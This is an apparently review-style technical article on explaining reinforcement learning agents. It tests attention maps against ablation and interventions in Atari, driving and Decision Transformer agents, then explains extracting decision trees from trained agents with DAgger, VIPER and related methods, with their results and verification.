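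They then added a penalty during training that kept each word's vector close to the original word, which lowered the average from 0.89 to 0.62. The predictions also came to depend much more on the weights. On film reviews, shuffling the weights now lowered F1 (on a scale of 100) by 43 points, compared with 13 for the ordinary network, while the penalty lowered performance without shuffling by only about one point. In a preliminary experiment with ordinary networks of one, two and three recurrent layers, shuffling lowered F1 by 13, 4 and 1 points respectively, which suggests that depth makes the problem worse. Tutek and Šnajder recommend such training methods but say that the result is "by no means" foolproof.

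The type of attention may also matter. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information the vectors at each attention rank carry about the output. The average rank correlation between weight and information was 0.80 for additive attention, which uses a small network to compute the scores, but only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the type used in transformers and in the driving agent that Wan and colleagues trained. The weights were also less reliable when they were close together. Wen and colleagues measured information in the vectors entering the attention layer, so their results do not show which original words mattered.

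More recent work mostly uses attention weights as an input to an explanation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) estimated which parts of a text influence a language model's response. They deleted random parts of 2,000 example texts, 32 times each, and measured how the probability of the response changed. From these results they learned a coefficient for each attention head, which sets how much to rely on that head's weights. For a new text, the method combines the weights using these coefficients, without further deletions.

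Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method made predictions about as good as those of methods that run many deletions for every new text, even for a model on which simply averaging the heads worked badly. Attention weights can therefore contain good evidence about what a response depends on, but the researchers needed ablations to find out which heads' weights contain it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to image regions. It uses the weights of every head in every layer, which means 1,152 heads in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads.

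*There is More to Attention* (2025) calls the dispute ongoing and proposes filtering attention maps statistically before using them to explain image classifiers. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as a partial explanation, but also removes the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening in the network. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much processing and testing the weights need, since few of these researchers would rely on a raw map alone.

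Interventions have a weakness too. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, and that later parts of a network can compensate for a missing head. This is the same problem as with agent B and the road sign.

### What carries over to agents

The arithmetic applies to any agent that passes a weighted sum of value vectors to later layers, which excludes Tang and colleagues' agent because it has no value vectors. Whether the findings about mixing apply depends on the agent's design. An agent that encodes each vehicle separately before a single attention layer resembles the simple encoders for which Jain and Wallace found closer agreement. An agent with several attention layers, or with a recurrent network before attention, is closer to the cases where agreement was weaker.

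The permutation and adversarial results are harder to apply to Wan and colleagues' agent. A film review may have dozens of words that support the same verdict, but the agent attends to seven vehicles, only one of which may be dangerously close. This is more like the diabetes task, in which changing the weights did change the prediction. In light traffic, where every vehicle is equally harmless, changing the weights may matter as little as it did for many film reviews.

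When two actions are almost tied, a change within the 0.01 tolerance can reverse an agent's choice and so alter the rest of the episode. Two sets of weights that count as equivalent for a single prediction may therefore produce quite different drives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights is easy to apply to reinforcement learning agents. An investigator can train a second agent whose weights are always equal and compare the two agents' returns. Their main objection, to imposing weights that the model would never have produced, is also easier to meet with agents than with text, because an investigator can move a vehicle in the simulator and let the agent compute its own new weights.

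## What do experiments on reinforcement learning agents show about attention?

Experiments on trained agents partly support using attention weights as explanations. One Atari agent kept roughly its usual score after researchers hid every region that received little weight in its attention maps, so the maps showed which regions the agent did not need. Inferring an agent's action from a map is harder. For agents that play from images, attempts to do this with attention maps or similar maps have succeeded in fewer than half of the states tested.

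### Cutting off the regions with small weights

In Mott and colleagues' Atari agent, each attention head spreads its weight over 540 locations on the screen. Suppose one location has a weight of 0.2 and the other 539 share the remaining 0.8 equally, at about 0.0015 each. A display of these weights would show one bright spot on a dark screen, although 80% of the weight would be in the dark part.

Mott and colleagues tested whether their agent relied on these small leftover weights. In every frame, they found each head's largest weight, set all weights below a fixed fraction of it to zero, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff in the example is 0.02, so the bright spot would get all the weight. They report no loss of performance on four games for fractions up to 0.1. The table gives the altered agent's score at 0.1 as a percentage of the original agent's score,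 from 15 runs of each.

| Game | Score after removing small weights |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

The margins are wide enough that the Breakout result is compatible with both no loss and a loss of more than 20%. The test also measured only the score, so the agent may have chosen different actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, an agent that turned left at a junction instead of right might eat just as many pellets and get the same score. An investigator could check the actions by giving both versions of the agent the same frames and memory and counting how often their choices differ.

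Even a perfect score with the dark regions cut off would show only that the bright ones together hold enough information to play well. It wouldn't show which of them a particular move depended on, which is what people most want to learn from the maps. If the map highlights the player, two ghosts and the displayed score, someone would have to remove these one at a time to find out. Each location also carries some information from neighbouring parts of the screen and from earlier frames, because the layers before attention mix this information together.

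### Comparing the maps with blurring and with human gaze

Mott and colleagues came closer to testing individual regions by comparing attention with an ablation. They let the agent play for more than 200 frames, then blurred one small area of the last frame at a time and measured how much the agent's action probabilities and value estimate changed. The value estimate is the predicted return from the current state. It is used in training, but the agent doesn't use it to choose an action.

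In the Ms. Pac-Man example, blurring the area right around the player changed the action probabilities most, and this area matched the bright region of one attention head. Another head's bright regions followed the corridors further ahead and matched the places where blurring changed the value estimate. The blurring results suggest that these corridors mattered more for the value estimate than for the agent's next move. A viewer who saw them light up would probably conclude instead that the agent had checked them for ghosts before moving.

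This is good evidence that some of the agent's attention tracks its actions, because blurring measures an effect on the output, which attention weights do not. It is also a reason not to merge the heads' maps into one. But Mott and colleagues give no figure for how closely the maps match, so it is unclear how often they would match in other frames and games.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared agents' saliency maps with the gaze of expert players. They trained agents without an attention mechanism on six Atari games and used blurring to make the maps. Agents make mistakes that experts don't, so they reach screens for which no gaze recordings exist. The researchers therefore trained a network on the existing recordings to predict where an expert would look. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real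 gaze on recordings it had not seen.

On 100 screens from each game, the average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after. During training, the similarity to human gaze rose as the agents' scores rose, and the average correlation between the two was 0.81. Similarity to human gaze can therefore be a sign that an agent is learning to play well.

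Comparing an attention map with human gaze can't show that the map is faithful. Gaze data record what a person looked at while playing, so a map that resembles them is plausible whatever the agent's decision depended on. For example, a hypothetical driving agent might brake when cars in the left lane slow down, while its attention map highlights the car in front. Human drivers watch the car in front, so this unfaithful map would match their gaze very well.

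A faithful map can also match human gaze poorly. Guo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. In Breakout, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 was most sensitive to the ball. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 was most sensitive to the number of lives left, which matters only in the long run and which people rarely look at. If the second agent does rely on that number, a faithful map has to highlight it, so it will match human gaze less closely. Guo and colleagues also note that players can keep something in mind without looking at it, so gaze is an incomplete record even of human attention.

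### Recovering the action from the explanation

If an explanation contains the reasons for an action, readers should be able to work out the action from it. Annasamy and Sycara (2018) ran an early test of this idea in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. Their Atari agent attends to a memory instead of to parts of the screen. For each possible action, the memory holds 20 keys, each paired with a fixed return between −25 and 25. The network turns the current screen into a list of 256 numbers and compares it with every key. Softmax converts the results into attention weights, and the Q-value of an action is the weighted sum of its 20 returns. For example, if the attention weights for "right" were 0.9 on a return of 25 and 0.1 on a return of −5, its Q-value would be 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × (−5) = 22.

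The attention weights in this agent completely determine its action, because each key has a single known number attached and no layers come after the attention. But a large weight shows only which return the agent expects, not what on the screen led it to expect that return. To make the keys readable, Annasamy and Sycara trained a second network, a decoder, to redraw screens from their 256 numbers, and then used it to draw a picture for each key. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures contained yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that these are positions of Pac-Man that the agent had memorised, each associated with an action.

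They then tested whether the pictures could replace the keys. They compared the current screen with each picture, turned the similarities into weights with softmax, and used these weights to calculate Q-values and choose an action. The agreement score is the share of states in which this action matched the agent's. In colour Ms. Pac-Man, the best of four decoders scored 0.31 and the other three scored between 0.17 and 0.30. No decoder scored above 0.20 on small grey images.

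Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so random guessing would score about 0.11. This baseline is too low for judging the pictures, because the agent doesn't use the actions equally. Annasamy and Sycara mention that three of them made up nearly 65% of its moves. The most common action must account for at least a third of that, so someone who always guessed it would be right more than a fifth of the time without looking at an explanation.

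The score of 0.31 measures how much information remains after the decoder turns keys into pictures. It is not a result about the attention weights, which would score 1 because the agent calculates its action from them. Annasamy and Sycara point out that the decoder never saw a key during training, which may explain some of the errors.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agreement score a general definition and tried to improve on this result using ablation. They removed one object at a time from the screen, such as a food pellet, and measured how much the network's score for each action fell. Each object counted as a vote for the action whose score fell most, so a pellet counted as a vote for "west" if removing it mainly lowered the score for "west". The action with the most votes became the prediction.

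Chen and colleagues count the votes in two ways. The cutoff method includes only objects within a chosen distance of the player. The distance-weighted method includes every object but multiplies its vote by exp(−d²), where d is its distance from the player, so an object at distance 2 counts about a twentieth as much as one at distance 1. The table shows the best agreement scores they report for each method. In Pac-Man, they counted only the votes of food pellets.

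| Game and input | Cutoff | Distance-weighted | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grids of object locations | 0.66 | 0.68 | not applicable |
| Pac-Man, images | 0.37 | 0.31 | not applicable |
| Pac-Man, images, agent with attention to a memory | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Space Invaders, images | 0.34 | 0.31 | not applicable |
| Breakout, images | 0.46 | 0.33 | not applicable |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the third row that their cutoff method does better than attention, but the evidence is weak. They copied the 0.31 from Annasamy and Sycara's paper instead of running that method again, so the scores come from different games played by separately trained agents. They also report the cutoff method at whichever distance gave the highest agreement. Their appendix gives lower scores for the same agent, with 0.32 for the cutoff method based on removing objects and 0.33 for a related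 ablation method. With those scores, the lead over attention is at most 0.02 instead of 0.08.

The difference between the first two rows is much larger. In the version with location grids, the network receives the exact position of every pellet and ghost. Random guessing among the four actions would score 0.25, so 0.68 is well above chance. Three methods that use gradients instead of removing objects scored between 0.27 and 0.30, barely better than guessing. The voting rule may explain part of the 0.68, because it uses human knowledge of the game by favouring nearby objects. A rule that always headed for the nearest food, without consulting the network, would be a useful baseline.

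Chen and colleagues had good reason to favour nearby objects. When they altered all the objects at a given distance in 6,000 states from 20 games, changes to distant objects rarely affected the agent's action. Yet two of their saliency maps gave high scores to food and ghosts far from the player. A map can therefore highlight an object strongly even though removing it does not change the agent's action.

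An agreement score may be low because the explanation is wrong about what mattered, or because it is right but leaves out information needed to choose an action. For example, an attention map could correctly highlight a ghost without showing whether the agent was fleeing it or chasing it, and both happen in Pac-Man.

Comparing agreement scores for one agent over time avoids some of these problems, because the method stays the same. Chen and colleagues compared four versions of the location-grid agent that won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of their test games. When only ghosts voted, the version that never won had an agreement score close to those of the better versions. They infer that the agent learned to avoid ghosts before it learned to clear the food.

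### Testing a claim by changing the game

An overall agreement score can't settle a specific claim, such as whether an agent has memorised positions. Annasamy and Sycara tested this claim about their own agents. They added a pellet next to a route that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. An agent that understood pellets would have made the short detour, but this one repeated its old moves, and its attention weights at first showed high confidence in them. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to shoot from the left edge, which worked against ships arranged in a triangle. When Annasamy and Sycara turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

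Mott and colleagues got the opposite result when they pasted an extra enemy fish into Seaquest, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it, fired and turned away. The fish was only an image, so it survived the shot, and the agent turned back and fired again. Adding the fish changed both the attention map and the actions, as expected if the agent acts on what it attends to. An agent without attention might well have shot the fish too, but in this agent information about the fish could reach the policy only through the attention heads.

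Both tests used hand-picked situations. Atrey and colleagues proposed a more systematic procedure. The investigator first writes the claim as a chain: these objects are highlighted, so the agent has learned to recognise this situation, so it will act in this way. The investigator then changes the game in a way that should have a definite result if the claim is true. Atrey and colleagues changed the game's program instead of editing the picture, so every test screen was one the game could draw. Besides the Breakout experiment with the tunnel, they tested two claims about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

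One claim was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them, because enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames and found no such pattern. The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12, when the claim requires clearly negative ones. The brightness also hardly changed when the researchers moved enemies closer to the player or further away.

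Wan and colleagues found that closer vehicles had higher attention weights, but this finding needs the same test. In their recordings, distance may have changed together with something else, such as how far the lane change had progressed. Only moving the vehicle could show whether distance itself affected the weights.

The second claim concerned the displayed score in Amidar, which was often as bright on the maps as the player. The agent may have used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, though by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The score therefore mattered, as its brightness on the maps suggested. But that brightness stayed almost the same under all four changes. Across the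 tests, the change in brightness had a correlation of at most 0.27 with the change in reward, so the maps could not show when a change to the score disrupted the agent's play.

Atrey and colleagues ran these experiments on three kinds of saliency map, made from gradients, from blurring and from masking objects. Their survey of published claims included attention maps, but their experiments did not, and their agents had no attention mechanism. Their criticism still applies to attention agents, although their numerical results do not, because it concerns the step from a bright region to a statement about what the agent has learned. "The agent aims at tunnels" and "the agent sets up trip-wires" both go well beyond a pattern of brightness, whether the brightness comes from blurring or from attention weights.

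The trip-wire claim would be easy to test. If the agent dodges because a bullet crosses a certain point, moving the bullet past that point one step sooner should make the agent dodge one step sooner. Moving the bullet by the same amount elsewhere should have no effect. This agent has memory, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes within one game work poorly for such agents, so each trial should start from the same saved state.

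### Attention over past steps in Decision Transformers

A separate question is whether an agent that attends to old observations needs them. Researchers have studied this in Decision Transformers, which learn from recordings of other agents' play without acting themselves. The network reads a sequence that lists the return still to come, the state, and the action taken at each step, and it learns to predict the next action. A user then sets a high target return, and the network predicts the action that would fit a recording with that return. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target.

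Ghanem, Ciblat and Ghogho (2023), in *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined the attention weights of such a network as it controlled Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. The network gave similar weights to all entries of the same kind, such as all past states, and its layers had learned similar patterns. These weights therefore don't show which moment led the robot to take a particular step. They suggest that the weights are similar because the network uses the same formula to compute the queries and keys for all entries of one kind. They also cite an earlier finding that a small network without attention, given only a state and a target return, performs about as well as a Decision Transformer.

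Ghanem and colleagues then trained a version that also had to predict states and returns, which gives the network more training signal for telling entries apart. Its attention became more selective, and it scored a total of 705 over nine sets of recordings, compared with 673 for the original, on a scale where an expert would get 100 on each set. Neither result shows that the attention maps became more faithful, because the researchers judged the maps by inspection and did not change the weights or the highlighted entries to see whether the action changed.

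Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decision ConvFormer*, found the same spread of attention in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The network gave weight to all of the last 20 time steps. In this kind of task the next state depends only on the current state and action, so most of that history should be unnecessary. To find the cause, they removed the queries and keys and let the network learn a single table of weights for all inputs. The learned table put nearly all the weight on recent entries, and the agent performed far better. They concluded that the even spread came from how attention computes its weights, not from the structure of the task.

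This led them to replace attention with local filters, which combine only the entries of the current and previous time steps and use the same multipliers for every input. The table gives average returns, where 100 is the level of an expert policy for the robots and the maze, and of a professional player for Atari.

| Tasks | Attention | Local filters | Local filters and one attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
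| Walking and running robots | 76.4 | 82.2 | not reported |
| Ant robot in a maze | 65.8 | 81.8 | not reported |
| Eight Atari games | 62.2 | 86.2 | 94.7 |

The last row is weak evidence that attention helps in games where rewards arrive late, because almost all of the gain from 86.2 to 94.7 comes from Breakout. The score there rose from 353 to 416, with a margin of 105 points over three training runs. The other seven games average 36.4 with attention, 48.1 with local filters and 48.8 with both. Filters therefore still outperform attention when Breakout is excluded, but there is little reason to add an attention layer back.

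Kim and colleagues' comparison shows that these tasks can be done well, and often better, without attention to the distant past. It doesn't show that the original Decision Transformer made no use of the distant past, because the network with filters is a different agent. The original may have used old entries and performed worse as a result. The result also depends on the task. In the grid that Esslinger and colleagues used, where the agent must remember the colour of a beacon, local filters alone would fail once the beacon passed out of their range.

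Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lawson and Qureshi took a Decision Transformer trained on one simulated robot and replaced its attention parameters with those learned on another robot. Performance hardly fell, which would be surprising if the attention weights showed which moments mattered for controlling a particular robot.

Kim and colleagues also set all the returns, all the past states or all the past actions to zero while the trained agents controlled Hopper. The Decision Transformer lost little performance in any of the three tests. The agent with local filters lost over 40% of its performance without the returns, over 40% without the past states, and nothing without the past actions. The Decision Transformer may have been resilient partly because past actions can often be inferred from the states that followed them. Zero is also a possible value for a return or a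 joint angle, so the network may have processed the zeros as real values. Still, the test shows why inspecting the attention maps is not enough. Ghanem and colleagues had concluded from the Walker2d maps that the Decision Transformer relies noticeably on past actions, but in Hopper it did almost as well without them.

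## How is a decision tree extracted from a trained agent?

A decision tree shows every step from state to action, which an attention display does not, so a person can follow it by hand to a single action. To extract a tree from a trained agent, researchers collect states, record the action the agent takes in each, and fit a tree to these pairs. The resulting tree depends heavily on which states they collect.

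### Splitting states by thresholds

Each test in a tree usually compares one number in the state with a threshold. The answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. The simple driving agent that can brake, hold its speed or accelerate might have this tree with three leaves:

- Gap to the car ahead of 30 metres or more: accelerate.
- Gap under 30 metres and closing speed above 3 metres per second: brake.
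- Gap under 30 metres and closing speed of 3 metres per second or less: hold speed.

The tree has two tests and three leaves, which makes five nodes. Its depth is 2, the largest number of tests on any path. If the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 5, the tree selects "brake". The path shows that it would have selected "hold speed" if the closing speed had been 3.

The most common way to grow a tree is CART (classification and regression trees). It tries the available tests on the recorded state-action pairs and keeps the one that separates the actions best. A standard measure of separation is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group, made with replacement, have different actions. If the agent braked in four recorded states, held its speed in two and accelerated in four, the impurity of that group is 1 − (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.64.

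| First test | States that pass | States that fail | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 0.64 |
| Gap under 30 metres | 4 brake, 2 hold | 4 accelerate | 0.27 |
| Closing speed above 3 | 4 brake, 1 accelerate | 2 hold, 3 accelerate | 0.40 |

The test on the gap gives the lowest impurity, so CART uses it first. CART then repeats the search within each group. The states with a large gap all have the same action and become a leaf, while a test on closing speed separates the other six into braking and holding. CART never revises an earlier test, which makes it fast, but a better tree of the same size may exist.

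### Why recordings of the agent are not enough

A skilled agent rarely gets into dangerous states, so its recordings contain few of them. Suppose the driving agent always stays at least 15 metres behind the car ahead. A tree fitted to its recordings might brake slightly late and end up 5 metres from that car. No recording shows what the agent would do there, so the tree's action depends on thresholds fitted to other states.

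*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case for this problem. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every remaining step. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so the learner could go wrong at every step. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected extra penalty would be at most 100 × 0.01 = 1.

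Researchers saw the problem in a racing game whose track floats in space. They trained a simple formula to imitate a human expert's steering. Recording more laps did not reduce the learner's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the learner often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away, so its recordings never showed how to get past one at close range.

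*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same difficulty in fitting trees to trained agents. A good pendulum agent quickly swings the pendulum upright and balances it for the rest of the episode, so most of its recordings show a nearly upright pendulum, and few show the swings that a clumsier policy would have to correct.

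### DAgger: letting the tree act

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a tree and a trained agent, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute the action the agent would have taken in each of those states, and add the new pairs to the old ones.
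5. Fit a new tree to all the pairs, and repeat from step 3.

An early tree might accelerate when it is 5 metres behind another car, where the agent's network would brake. The researcher adds that state, labelled "brake", to the data so that the next tree can learn from it. A trained network suits this method because it can label any number of states, which would exhaust a human expert. After a set number of rounds, the researcher keeps the tree that does best in a validation test.

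In the racing game, after 15 training rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra loss grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of time steps, under certain conditions, including that the expert can recover quickly from any single mistake. The proof does not cover trees grown with CART, because it requires a kind of learning algorithm that doesn't exist for them.

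Engelhardt and colleagues tested a method closely related to DAgger on seven control tasks. They started with 20,000 recorded states and added 1,000 per round from the best tree so far. They compared ordinary trees with oblique trees, in which each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. The table gives the smallest depth, up to 10, at which a tree solved each of five tasks. The other two needed only one test in all four versions.

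| Task | Ordinary, agent's recordings | Ordinary, tree acts | Oblique, agent's recordings | Oblique, tree acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cart-pole with swing-up | none | none | none | 7 |
| Lunar lander | none | none | none | 2 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pendulum | none | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Letting the tree act while collecting training data helped oblique trees on all five tasks, but it helped ordinary trees only on the pendulum, because better data cannot make up for tests that are too simple. The lunar lander tree has three tests and 31 parameters, compared with 9,797 parameters in the agent's network.

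Oblique tests are harder to read, however. The test for cart-pole, where a cart moves to balance a pole, multiplies the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed each by its own multiplier, then adds the results. Engelhardt and colleagues varied the multipliers one at a time and found that the pole's angle mattered most. For many other tests, the input with the largest multiplier was not the most important one, so a large multiplier, like a large attention weight, does not necessarily mean a large effect.

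The agent's labels can also be poor in states it never visits. Engelhardt and colleagues tried labelling random states instead of states reached by letting the tree act. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent's network gave odd actions in regions that no successful episode enters. The tree copied some of them and needed a depth of 5 instead of 1.

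### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats every disagreement between tree and agent as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which uses the agent's Q-values to concentrate on states where a mistake is costly. Each state s gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

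where V(s) is the return the agent expects from that state. For a deterministic agent, this equals the Q-value of the action it takes. The table shows two states with the same best outcome.

| State | Q-value of the agent's action | Lowest Q-value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Car ahead stops suddenly | 10 | −90 | 100 |

VIPER first runs the agent to collect states and actions. In each later round, it runs the latest tree, labels the states the tree reaches with the agent's actions and adds them to the data, as DAgger does. It then draws a new training set at random from all the data, with each state-action pair's chance of selection proportional to its weight, and grows a new tree on this set with CART. If the data contain 1,000 clear-road states and one sudden stop, each kind has a total weight of 100. The sudden stop will therefore make up about half the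 new training set and strongly influence the tree that CART grows.

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds, which may not be the last. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) describes this final choice as validation on additional episodes.

The weighting follows from an exact relation between Q-values and lost return. If discounting is left out, then

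agent's return − tree's return = expected sum of [V(s) − Q(s, tree's action)]

where the sum runs over the states the tree visits. Disagreements that cost nothing add nothing to this sum. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor in which the best policy goes left and then turns off at one particular place. In a version with 30 time steps, the turning leads to a reward of 30, while the far right end of the corridor gives 29.5. A policy that always goes left agrees with the agent everywhere except at the turning, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns 29.5.

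VIPER's weight is a cautious version of the loss in the formula, calculated as if any mistake would be the worst one possible. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −90, the state gets a weight of 100. CART then penalizes the second action as much as the third, even though the second is nearly as good as the first.

For agents that have action probabilities but no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability instead. With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.25 for holding and 0.05 for accelerating, the highest and lowest logarithms differ by about 2.6. This difference measures how strongly the agent prefers one action over another, which may not match how much the return depends on the choice.

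### What the extracted trees achieved

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for two versions of Pong, for cart-pole and for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees earned the maximum reward. Cart-pole is weak evidence for the method, since a tree with a single test can solve it. Atari Pong shows the benefit of the weighting more clearly, because DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

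A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, too many for anyone to keep in mind, although the path for a single state passes through far fewer nodes. The Pong agent's network receives images, but the tree that imitates it receives the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, which a separate program extracts from those images. The tree's tests therefore can't show which parts of the image the network used.

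Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted to do formal verification, which means proving that a property holds for every state in a given range instead of checking a sample. Trees suit this because they divide the states into regions with simple boundaries and apply a simple rule in each. In their simplified version of Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses by missing the ball. The researchers knew the exact rules of motion, so a program called a solver could search for any starting position from which the tree would lose.

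The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a test at the top that selects a safer action in this situation. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. For each fix, they proved that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is above a set minimum. Each check took less than five seconds.

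The other results are more limited. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a simplified model of the physics. Stability is a further property, which requires the system to settle at its target from any nearby starting point. Neither the first tree nor the network had it, so the team extracted a new tree from a conventional controller and proved stability close to the target, again with approximate physics.

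Without a model of Atari Pong, it was only possible to calculate how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

An extracted tree can replace the network that drives the car, or it can explain the network while the network keeps driving. In the second case the tree is a surrogate, and everything it shows about the network is a prediction. For example, suppose the car brakes when the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 5, and the tree shows that it would have held its speed at a closing speed of 3. This is certain if the tree controls the car, but if the network does, someone has to run the network on the altered state to find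 out.

A tree that controls the car is also an exact account of the policy, because the tests on the path are the whole calculation from the inputs to the action. But it doesn't show why the threshold is 30 metres and not 25, or what will happen after the car brakes. If another network measures the gap from camera images, the tree doesn't explain how that network works.

A proof about the tree also does not apply to the network. The proof for simplified Pong covers the repaired tree, and the original network might still lose from some position. A flaw in the tree may not exist in the network either. Bastani and colleagues note that the network did not have the failure they found in the tree, but that they could not tell whether it had others. To transfer the proof, they would have to show that the network acts safely wherever the tree does, which means verifying the network itself.

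A tree meant to replace the agent should be trained differently from one meant to explain it. VIPER gives little weight to states where all actions are nearly equal. This makes sense for a replacement, because mistakes in those states barely affect the return. But someone who wants an explanation may well ask about an action in such a state, where the tree has had little training to match the network. Engelhardt and colleagues' oblique trees matched or beat their agents' returns on six of the seven tasks. A higher return helps an engineer who wants to use the tree in place of the agent, but it also proves that the two policies differ. An equal return doesn't guarantee that the tree matches the agent closely either.

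Researchers do not always separate using a tree to explain an agent from using it to replace the agent. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that their trees explain the agent "in a sense" and can also replace it. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* calls VIPER's trees "surrogate policies". Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state in *MAVIPER* that they want to deploy the trees, so they measure how well the trees perform their tasks.

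MAVIPER extracts decision trees for teams of agents. If each tree learns alongside teammates that are still networks, it may coordinate badly once the teammates are trees as well. MAVIPER therefore runs all the current trees together when it collects data. It also discards training states in which too few of the trees would choose the right action, because one correct choice may be of little use if the rest of the team is wrong. According to Saulières, this produces better and more robust policies than applying VIPER to each agent separately.

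### Trees trained directly as policies

A tree meant for deployment does not have to imitate a network. Imitation can be harmful, because the agent's best action may depend on skills that a small tree lacks. For example, a driving agent might enter a narrow gap because it can steer precisely afterwards. A small tree that copied the entry but not the steering would crash, so it would be better off staying in its lane. VIPER's Q-values do not reflect this danger, because they assume that the agent, rather than the tree, chooses every action after the first.

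In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) train a network whose policy is always equivalent to a tree. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. In their modified version, the policy starts each time step with only the possible range of every input, such as 0 to 100 metres for a gap, instead of the state itself. It can then act or test an input, which incurs a small penalty. Testing whether the gap is below 30 metres narrows the range to 0–30 or 30–100.

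The policy's choices depend only on the results of its tests, so they form a tree. To extract the tree, a program follows both possible results of every test until it reaches an action. The network is then no longer needed. Topin and colleagues call the tree "an exact representation of the learned behavior, not an approximation". The penalty for each test discourages large trees.

They compared this method, called CUSTARD, with VIPER over 50 trials per task. One task requires the agent to make items in the right order. The second is a three-lane road where the first lane gives 10% less reward and the other two have potholes. The table gives results for the version of each method they selected for closer comparison.

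| Task | VIPER: reward | VIPER: depth | CUSTARD: reward | CUSTARD: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making items | −4.00 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 3.92 |
| Road with potholes | 46.31 | 9.18 | 49.18 | 9.74 |

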